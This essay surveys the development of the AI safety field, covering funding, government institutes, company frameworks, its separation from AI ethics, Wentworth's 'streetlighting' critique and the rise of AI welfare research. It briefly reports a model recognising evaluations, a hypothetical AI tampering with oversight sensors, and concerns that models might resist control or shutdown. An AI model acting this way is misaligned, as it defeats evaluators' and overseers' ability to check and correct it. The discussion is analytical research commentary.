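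In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute tested models for security risks, as its new name suggests, and in April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

Governments gave these institutes money and authority, but much of the expertise came from the network that philanthropists had been supporting. Transformer reports that Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, became head of safety at the American centre. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, began as a project of an organisation Christiano had founded.

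The companies' frameworks now influence everyday priorities at least as much as academic agendas do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for severe risks. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks typically name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do if a model has them. Researchers then have to design tests for those abilities, and harms without a threshold tend to get less attention.

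Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) compared OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. All five had legal obligations under SB 53, a California law on transparency about AI risks, and four had them under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind had published a detailed research agenda, while OpenAI had none for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of the staff at every company. The review's definition of AI safety excludes policy and most work on misuse, and Arb Research's staff spent only about two hours on each entry.

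The companies also choose which research methods become part of releasing a model. In May 2026 Anthropic published a technique that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. When its researchers used the technique to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found signs in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts that the model had identified the exchange as a test, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Also in May 2026, the European Union provisionally agreed the first amendments to its AI law, leaving the obligations for general-purpose models unchanged.

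### Following the money

The genealogy lists about $764 million in grants up to 2025. Philanthropists account for roughly $415 million, governments for $339 million and companies for $9 million. The compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the government total includes money that governments had announced but not yet spent, such as five years of funding in Canada and four in Australia.

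Definitions also affect the totals for individual funders. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The genealogy lists only about $28 million for the funder's technical safety grants in 2024, and notes that the funder itself put the figure at about $50 million. The $205 million covers much more than technical research, so these figures need not contradict one another, but they aren't interchangeable.

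The biggest gap is companies' spending on their own researchers. The genealogy finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and calculates that the topic gets 37 times as much scientific attention as that funding would predict. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had interpretability teams for years, and their salaries and computing costs do not appear in any list of grants. The apparent mismatch may therefore exist mostly because companies, rather than grantmakers, funded the work.

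This gap also makes it hard to judge complaints about funders' influence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The small sum in direct grants is evidence against his claim about grantmakers. But they could have influenced the topic through training programmes, which the genealogy counts under field-building, a separate category totalling $326 million.

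Money from AI companies may soon matter even more. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* anticipates unprecedented sums from share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and from OpenAI's foundation. Grants that look independent of these companies would then depend on the companies' success.

### The separation from AI ethics

Researchers in *AI ethics* study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair treatment by automated systems. Many draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and ask whose interests a system serves as well as whether it does what its designers intended. Some accuse AI safety researchers of diverting money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too general to guide the design of a model.

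*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) in 2026, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 44.6 per cent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 per cent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 per cent both.

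They then found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one group. If authors in groups of these sizes had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. The separation is real, but 83.1 per cent may exaggerate it, because 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists. The study's percentages for the two groups and for the whole network are consistent with one another if the calculation left these authors out or assigned each of them to one group.

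Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between safety and ethics researchers as fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two groups. But when they shuffled the group labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, as in other research networks. Their evidence on distance is better, because only 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

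The study excludes preprints, company reports and online forums, where much AI safety work appears, and co-authorship does not show who reads whom. Its findings still fit the history of the agenda. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute funded projects on economics, law and weapons alongside technical ones. A year later the most influential agenda set fairness and privacy aside, and the largest funder gave economic harms lower priority. AI ethics had its own origins and conferences, so it might have grown apart from AI safety anyway, but these choices gave the two groups fewer reasons to meet.

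### Field-building or the success of language models?

The timing of each change gives a first indication of its cause. The 2016 agenda, the early work on human feedback and interpretability, and several of the non-profits came before ChatGPT. The government institutes, most of the growth in papers, and much of the interest from students came afterwards. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

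Deliberate field-building probably explains who was ready to work on AI safety when interest grew. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that maintained itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. The paper uses the example of an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers in the evenings. The example shows how recruitment could work, but not how many researchers entered the field that way or would have entered it without the advice.

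The companies all have large language models but differ in how much safety research they do. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, which people from the safety community founded. It lists two at xAI, both nominally concerned with misuse, although xAI's founder, Musk, paid for most of the 2015 grants. It also says that Chinese AI companies often make no attempt at safety, though more Chinese academics are taking up the subject. These differences should be smaller if building a language model were enough to produce safety research. The companies also differ in age, resources and the laws they face, so the founders' interests are only part of the explanation.

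The arrival of language models probably caused most of the change in methods. MIRI had a head start of more than a decade and grants from the field's main funder, but its approach did not become dominant. Researchers moved away from the mathematics of idealised agents once they had systems to experiment on, a shift that critics regard as a move to easier problems. In this field, new technology overturned an early lead much faster than models of increasing returns would lead one to expect.

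RLHF owes something to both commercial demand and earlier safety research. Companies that wanted to sell chatbots needed models that followed instructions, and they would probably have found some way to train them without help from safety researchers. But safety researchers had worked on the problem first, so the companies already employed people who understood it. More neural network researchers might have been in a similar position if someone had supported them through the 1970s.

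The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is harder to attribute to language models, since the same models can cause the harms that each group studies. This separation may be the longest-lasting effect of choices that a few researchers and funders made in 2015 and 2016. One could test this in countries where AI safety developed later and with government money. If researchers there also divide into separate safety and ethics groups, the early American and British choices probably mattered less than differences in the researchers' training.

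## Whether AI safety settled on the wrong problems, and what AI welfare can learn

Some AI safety researchers think the turn towards experiments on language models took the field away from the problems that matter most. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a much-discussed post from December 2024, John Wentworth wrote that he had hoped alignment would stop being pre-paradigmatic and then progress much faster. He now thought it had partly settled, but on the wrong problems. He called this *streetlighting*, comparing the field to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

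He assumed that the popular research was useless, linked to essays that argue this, and set out to explain how the field came to focus on it. His explanation could therefore be right even if the research is more useful than he thinks.

### How easy problems could win

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people could not catch it misreporting. Bob works on *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work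 makes a catastrophe less likely.

Even if newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, this process can fill a field with people like Bob. As an invented example, suppose 50 people start on each kind of problem, and each year half of those on hard problems give up, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones, so 85 per cent of the survivors work on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that the result would be the same if the easy problems were the most valuable.

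AI companies add to the effect. Wentworth describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another has views that could be stretched to justify the race. The chief executive adopts the more convenient views, perhaps sincerely, and an even more convenient version spreads through his company.

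Wentworth thought newcomers also turn away from hard problems before anyone pressures them to. His example is Carol, who notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People would then be unable to see its failures, learn from them or train it to avoid them. She briefly wonders whether people could do without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier work will help a little, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. Wentworth expected that if someone talked her out of one justification, she would soon offer another.

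Wentworth blamed recruitment for much of this. He thought most newcomers had come through university clubs for *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. These clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering students, who did not know enough to start work on the hardest problems. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He also wanted them to form a largely separate community with its own venues, and pointed to ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an early example.

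Kuhn thought it normal for scientists in a mature field to choose puzzles they can solve, as Bob does, but only after an impressive achievement had given them reason to think the puzzles were worth solving. Wentworth is in effect complaining that alignment researchers started on the puzzles without such an achievement.

### Is tractability a good reason?

A reader who reviewed Wentworth's post about a year later replied that much of what he called streetlighting was correct prioritisation. The value of working on a problem depends on the chance of progress as well as the problem's importance. Suppose that solving a hard problem is worth 100 units and solving an easier one is worth 5. One more researcher would raise the chance of solving the hard problem by 0.01 percentage points, or the easier one by 1 percentage point. Her expected contribution is 0.01 units on the hard problem and 0.05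 on the easier one, so she should choose the easier one.

Wentworth would say that solving the easier problem is worth nothing, because the solution will not work on much more capable systems. In the discussion under the post, he proposed testing whether a piece of work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem. But he conceded that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. That leaves a narrower disagreement about which experimental work carries over to stronger systems and how much time remains.

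Directing people to the hard problems is also difficult when theorists disagree about which problems those are. Another commenter noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth linked to all differed. The commenter thought that researchers who persisted with a doomed or irrelevant problem had probably done as much damage as those who chose easy ones, in which case Alice may have been right to leave.

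The best argument for moving some people back to theory is that far more researchers now do experimental work, so one more theorist may add more than one more experimenter. This could be true even if the average experiment is more useful than the average theorem. A funder could accept this as a case for transient diversity without accepting Wentworth's view of the field.

### Is alignment worse than other fields?

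The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, a large amount of weak alignment research doesn't show that the field has failed. Wentworth agreed about how much work is weak but said that in alignment the weak work was also the most popular.

Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in mainstream AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with size. Both turned out to be very important. If good alignment work is as unpopular now as those papers were then, the field may be healthier than it looks. But researchers working on more capable models could correct their mistake, because anyone could eventually see that larger models worked better. An alignment method for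 systems that do not yet exist may not be tested in this way until it is too late to choose another.

Some evidence from 2025 suggests that popular alignment topics can lose support. Late that year, Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Selection for visible results evidently doesn't protect a topic forever, though a company may drop a topic because it has stopped producing results rather than because it was the wrong one.

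The same article gives evidence for Wentworth's point about companies. A former OpenAI researcher said there was "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. This is one person's account of one company, but even the reviewer who thought Wentworth's post did more harm than good agreed that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

### Who the recruits are

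Figures from MATS, the mentoring programme for new researchers, did not fit Wentworth's description. A representative said that only about 20 per cent of participants in the previous four rounds had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on X, while student groups ranked sixth.

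These figures undermine the claim about student clubs more than the claim about ability, because they don't measure how many participants could make progress on a hard problem. Some professionals may also have first heard of AI risk at a student club years earlier. But Wentworth's evidence that physicists do better was mainly his impression of people he had met, including those at ILIAD.

The many physicists in the phage group give his proposal some support. But Delbrück had them study viruses that multiply quickly in a dish, rather than heredity in its most complicated form. Their success came partly from finding a system that was easier to study.

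Other commenters thought the field was short of people willing to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein did, rather than short of technical skill. Hiring physicists would not help much with that if they still had to renew a grant every six months. The rise in applications to MATS allows a rough test of whether ability was the main obstacle. By late 2025 its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's, so its organisers could be selective. If ability was the obstacle, more of the newer participants should be taking on hard problems and staying with them. If they still leave those problems, short grants and the demand for visible results are the more likely cause.

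### Experiments on real systems

Wentworth's most direct opponents think alignment researchers' worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment. Early theorists reasoned from analogies with evolution and from idealised agents, some with unlimited computing power. In the opponents' view, those assumptions did not describe the neural networks that companies later built. Experiments also stop researchers from fooling themselves, which is easy in a long chain of abstract reasoning.

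Defenders of theory reply that idealisation is normal. Machine learning researchers accept a standard proof that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, even though real networks are finite. The defenders add that experimenters need theory to predict how a superintelligent system would behave, because no such system exists to test.

*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a survey by someone who works in the field, compares the current state of alignment research with a pessimistic list of obstacles Yudkowsky published in 2022. It concludes that much of the progress has come in the past four or five years, as the field grew and concentrated on language models. People who do that work have reason to rate it highly, and Wentworth says progress on today's models will not carry over.

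Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests supports both sides. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers face a mild version of Carol's problem with the sensors. But Anthropic's researchers learned about this recognition by experimenting on a real model with an interpretability tool, which a theorist without such access could not have done.

### What would settle the dispute

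Wentworth's account of how people end up on easy problems would be fairly simple to test. A training programme could record which problem each participant chose, how promising independent judges thought it was, and what the participant was working on three years later. If people leave hard problems at about the same rate as easy ones, selection is not the explanation. Nobody seems to have published such records, although programmes such as MATS presumably have much of the information.

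It is harder to find out whether the popular problems are the wrong ones. Researchers could apply methods that were popular in 2024, unchanged, to each new generation of models. If the methods kept working as capability increased, that would count against Wentworth's view, while repeated failure would support it. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as working, and also agree on whether a method's success on ten successive models is good evidence that it would work on one far more capable than people.

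Wentworth's remedy has a drawback that he did not discuss at length. A separate community can protect an unpopular approach, as psychology and neuroscience did for neural networks in the 1970s. But people who mostly talk to one another may also reinforce one another's confidence, and the post was harsh enough to annoy possible allies. Participants at the ILIAD conference were divided over the post, and one organiser worried that dismissing mainstream work would make theory harder to defend.

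### Insularity

Critics outside the field think AI safety is already too separate. Transformer describes funders, non-profits and company researchers who live and work in a few neighbourhoods, mostly around San Francisco and in London, and are often friends or partners. Much of their work appears as preprints or forum posts. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, they repeatedly said that the people they wanted to reach were already working with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

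Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. A paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, made a more serious criticism. It compared research on scheming to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted to believe that apes could use language over-interpreted what they saw. It also noted that most papers reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Danchev and colleagues' study of gene claims suggests that agreement within such a group is weak evidence.

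The main defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even a fast conference takes about three months, which in this area is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also poor, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Most machine learning researchers now rely on preprints too, so AI safety is only partly unusual. It is also quicker to work with acquaintances than to vet strangers.

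The need for speed is a good reason to publish before review, but it does little to justify skipping review afterwards. A safety group could release a result at once and pay a university team with no ties to its funder to repeat the experiment. Lack of access to models is a harder problem, because outsiders cannot repeat work on a system they cannot use. The gap in access varies, though, and some company employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

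### Too many researchers?

Another complaint is that training programmes focus too heavily on preparing people for research. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by guneyusulturker, gives a talent pipeline "over-optimized for researchers" as an example of what many people think went wrong. One critic counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships that year. Only three were for people who did not want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, leadership, policy expertise and media work ranked as the most valuable skills to recruit.

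The critic argued that this wastes talent in two ways. Rejected applicants may conclude that they have nothing to offer, though someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding in government. Employers filling other jobs also tend to choose former researchers, because a fellowship shows commitment that outsiders have few ways to demonstrate.

An experienced hiring manager in the field replied that one can teach a technically trained person to manage, but cannot easily teach a manager enough to judge which research deserves priority. The manager also said that committed applicants had little trouble showing their commitment. This is convincing for people who will run research teams, but less so for lobbyists, journalists and event organisers, who need to understand the research but not to choose it. By 2026 MATS had a field-building track, so the programmes have started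 to respond.

Wentworth wants the training programmes to recruit fewer and stronger researchers, while the critics of training want them to recruit more people for work other than research. Neither would be satisfied by another twenty research fellowships of the usual kind.

### AI welfare takes shape

AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what people should do if they might. Researchers also call such systems *digital minds*. The field is at about the stage AI safety had reached in 2015, with a few small organisations, a first large round of grants and no agreed agenda. *Digital minds governance* (2026), based on interviews with 29 experts between February and April, found no clear paradigm, few jobs and "no settled research agendas". It estimated that a motivated newcomer could get close to the frontier of research within months.

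Much of the early agenda came from the 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others. They argued there was a realistic possibility that AI systems would soon be conscious, or would pursue goals of their own in a way that matters morally. Anthropic had supported the report and went on to hire Kyle Fish as an AI welfare researcher. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025*, the company also let models end distressing exchanges, discussed welfare in the documents it publishes with new models, and had Long's organisation, Eleos AI Research, carry out an outside assessment. Google researchers held a conference on AI consciousness three years after the company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said its chatbot was sentient.

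In AI welfare, as in AI safety in 2016, a small group is helping to set the questions, supply the tests and advise the company that uses them. Eleos has published five priorities: practical interventions, cooperation between people and AI, using AI progress in welfare research, standard welfare tests and credible communication.

Money for AI welfare research comes largely from philanthropists who already support AI safety. Longview Philanthropy coordinated the first large funding call for the field in 2025, and Good Ventures, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, appears newly willing to fund such work. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview says it helped to catalyse the field that year. It directed more than $50 million in total, but that included money for work on nuclear weapons and AI policy, so the figure doesn't show how much went to AI welfare. The Astera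 Institute plans to spend over $600 million in a decade on neuroscience research into how brains produce consciousness and intelligence, which is far more than the grants available for AI welfare.

Longview's 2026 call offered $50,000 to $2 million for projects, as well as fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff (2026) explained how Longview's priorities had changed in a year. It now wanted more work on *valence*, meaning what it is for an experience to be good or bad, because researchers had concentrated on whether AI systems are conscious at all. It also wanted research on whether models can report accurately on their own states, on trade between AI agents, and on how society should respond.

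Wentworth's worry about easy problems also applies to AI welfare. A student can ask a language model about its inner states and have a paper within months, whereas someone studying what makes an experience bad may go years without a result. *Digital minds governance* assumes that nobody will settle the question of consciousness soon, and asks what society should do in the meantime. One could call this streetlighting or a sensible response to a problem that philosophers have failed to solve for centuries.

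### Lessons taken from AI safety

The people organising AI welfare know the criticisms of AI safety and are trying to avoid some of its mistakes. The experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* mostly preferred quiet institution-building to loud public campaigns. *Digital minds governance* stresses that newcomers need not be philosophers or machine learning researchers, and particularly calls for people from law, policy and the social sciences. It also recommends that AI welfare and AI safety coordinate closely, so that measures to help one do not harm the other. AI safety and AI ethics had much less contact in their early years.

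AI welfare has been slower to move beyond AI safety's recruiting channels. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports that MATS and two similar programmes, SPAR and the Future Impact Group, all ran fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience in early 2026. Using these programmes trains people quickly and cheaply, but it draws on a community whose members already share many assumptions.

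Several of the interviewed experts said the field was philosophically narrow. It relies heavily on *computational functionalism*, the view that anything running the right kind of computation would have a mind, whatever it is made of. If this view is wrong, a welfare test based on what a model computes may measure nothing of moral importance. The experts suggested engaging with religious thinkers and with researchers in China, and Longview has begun to invite proposals on religion. A reply to guneyulasturker's post objected that both AI safety and AI welfare assume capable machines will resemble animals, with a single viewpoint and an interest in survival. It recommended Eric Drexler's work on other ways to organise intelligence.

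All the experts who discussed field-building supported it, but the interviewers had chosen people whose work made them likely to have useful views on the subject. Such people would probably want more field-building.

### The case against promoting the field

The most prominent opponent is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (September 2026), he argued that AI systems have no feelings and that developers must not train them to act as if they did. He mainly criticized the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. It tells Claude that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count for their own sake. Suleyman thinks that a system trained on this will come to expect freedoms and protections, and that people may then be unable to control it.

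Microsoft competes with Anthropic, and Suleyman's claim that AI is not conscious is more confident than the science allows. When he wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of consciousness, Long pointed out that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems. But the argument about control does not depend on whether AI is conscious, because a model could behave as if it had rights without feeling anything. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing how they respond to shutdown.

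In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) object to legal personhood for AI. They accept that machines might one day be conscious, but think current neural networks are unlikely to be, because of their design. They argue that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would not be the kind that grounds a person's rights, partly because leading systems increasingly work as swarms. Aguirre is at the Future of Life Institute, which held the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, so the people who built AI safety disagree with each other about this as well as with outsiders. Hoel and Aguirre recommend, among other things, keeping AI non-conscious. Engineers would need to know which designs to avoid, so someone would still have to do part of the research on AI consciousness.

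Other critics focus more on priorities. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that other challenges deserve scarce resources more. Most supporters of AI welfare accept that caution can also do harm. *Digital minds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the subject with animal welfare and argues that giving AI systems too many rights could be as dangerous as giving them too few. It recommends building the capacity to make good decisions, which supports the field but not campaigning on behalf of AI systems.

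An incident in September 2026 showed how quickly publicity about research can become hard to control. In *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) describes a program that let people talk to small language models while a signal pushed the models towards words about pain. The programmer borrowed the method from *The Pain Axis*, which found that models acted as if they felt pain but did not claim that they consciously felt it. Some journalists and commentators treated it as evidence that the models were conscious of pain. Critics demanded that GitHub, the site hosting the program, remove it, and some reportedly sent its creator death threats.

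Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the paper, condemned the program as gratuitously cruel. He had already argued in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (Berg, 2025) that nobody could reasonably dismiss the possibility that leading AI systems are conscious, and in early 2026 he founded a non-profit to study the question. In a field this small, the same person may run the experiments, argue for their importance and answer for how strangers use them. Cryonics and nanotechnology both suffered when they drew more public attention than the evidence justified, but AI welfare researchers have less control over when the public takes notice, because many people already talk to chatbots and form their own opinions.

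### Whether the work can wait

Some supporters ask whether they should leave the hardest questions to future AI systems. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* considers this for AI welfare. It argues that most digital minds, if any ever exist, will appear after the transition to advanced AI, so the long-run effects of current decisions matter most. That favours steps that would be good whether or not AI systems turn out to matter morally, and it makes hard-to-reverse mistakes especially serious.

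The experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* said that larger historical forces may override today's policies, in which case there is little hurry to influence them. They also thought it possible that early rules would become the basis for later ones and prove hard to change. Nearly all of them opposed legislation for now. The experts also criticized bills in several American states that would ban legal personhood for AI, in some cases by declaring that AI cannot be conscious.

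If AI systems take over much of the research, there could be less time to change its agenda. The systems might carry out whichever programme their developers give them and produce years' worth of results before anyone questions its assumptions. One commenter on Wentworth's post expected such systems to share researchers' preference for easy problems and to be much better at them. Others argued instead that if only a few years remain, an agenda that breaks with current methods has little chance of being adopted in time, so researchers should work within the existing one.

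Automation could also make agendas easier to change. Myers found that human scientists are expensive to redirect, but AI systems doing research would have no careers to protect, and a funder could set a thousand of them to work on a neglected approach overnight. In AI welfare, though, they would be studying systems like themselves. A developer that has trained a model to be unsure of its moral status, or to deny that it has any, would struggle to tell how much that training had shaped the model's conclusions.
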